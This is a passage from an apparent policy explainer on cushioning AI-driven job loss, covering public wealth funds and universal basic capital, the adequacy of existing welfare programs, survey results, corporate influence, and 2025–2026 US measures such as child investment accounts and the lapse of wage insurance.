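One version is a public fund that holds shares and pays dividends to everyone, as Alaska's oil-revenue fund does. Another, called universal basic capital, gives people assets of their own. AI Frontiers argues that property rights last and grow, while a basic income needs continuing political support. It reports that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson want experiments to begin now, because spreading ownership widely would take several decades even in the most ambitious cases.

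To pay 270 million adults $1,000 a year from a 4% annual payout, a fund needs $6.75 trillion. If the government contributed $300 billion a year and the fund earned 5% after inflation, reaching that size would take more than 15 years. A fund started today would therefore be almost useless in 2028, modestly useful in 2040 and most valuable after that. It would complement unemployment insurance, which is most useful if disruption comes early.

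The assets a country owns may also rise in value if wages fall. If AI disappoints, the country still has a portfolio of shares, although it may have overpaid for those in AI companies. Requiring AI companies to hand over shares would avoid the expense of buying them, but it would reduce investors' returns and might lead new companies to set up in other countries. A government that depends on AI dividends may become reluctant to regulate the companies that pay them. Spreading the fund across the whole stock market would reduce this conflict of interest.

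### Whether existing programs are enough

The policy writer Matt Bruenig thinks the problem requires far fewer new policies than these proposals suggest. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, he argues that the solutions to insecurity "have already been figured out" and that productive technology makes them easier to implement. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, retired, ill or caring for someone, and public programs already support many of them.

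This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a society can't function when most people don't work. It doesn't show that the existing programs would reach a laid-off manager of 45 quickly enough, which depends mainly on eligibility rules and computers, or that voters would pay for them. In the survey, 57.1% of the public but only 13.7% of the economists supported a job guarantee, and 56.8% of the economists opposed it. Basic income had the support of 47.9% of the public and 37.4% of the economists. In a crisis, a government may come under pressure to adopt a program that most economists think would work badly, which is a reason to test the alternatives beforehand.

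Companies and other interest groups will try to shape whatever governments build. Training providers want subsidies whether or not their students find jobs, and a large AI company might welcome a reporting rule that smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic has committed $200 million to research trials and evaluations of economic policies. This could produce badly needed evidence, but it also gives a company with a large stake in the results some influence over what gets studied. Independent evaluation, published data, automatic expiry dates and simple eligibility rules would help. For example, covering everyone who has lost a job, rather than only those who lost one to AI, would avoid years of argument about causes.

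### What governments have done

Governments have moved furthest on measurement and planning. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, which Tawil calls a positive step. In March 2025, New York began asking employers that file mass layoff notices whether automation was a reason. Employers have little incentive to say yes, so their answers probably understate automation's role.

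The American tax law of July 2025 contains small versions of two of these proposals, although Congress didn't pass it to prepare for AI. Starting in July 2026, it opens federal student grants to job training courses as short as eight weeks, which are similar to the fast credentials Tawil recommends. It also puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that deposit would be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. This is a form of broad capital ownership, but it leaves out every current worker, and the earliest recipients will reach adulthood in 2043.

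The same law also permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, which lowers the tax on machines but leaves payroll taxes unchanged. This may raise investment and growth, but it also makes replacing a worker cheaper at the margin, the opposite of what people who worry about automation have asked for.

Brookings, a research institute, describes elected officials, candidates and scholars who favor larger measures, including more generous unemployment insurance, token taxes and public wealth funds. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* gives costs for another, a new kind of protection for displaced workers. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse failing to help workers today. In June 2026 AI Frontiers judged that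 governments were "not remotely prepared" to respond coherently on the scale the problem will require.

Wage insurance shows the clearest gap between proposals and action. It has some of the best evidence of any measure here, takes little time to set up and suits most timelines in which people can still find other work. The United States had a working program for people who lost jobs to trade, but in July 2022 Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse.
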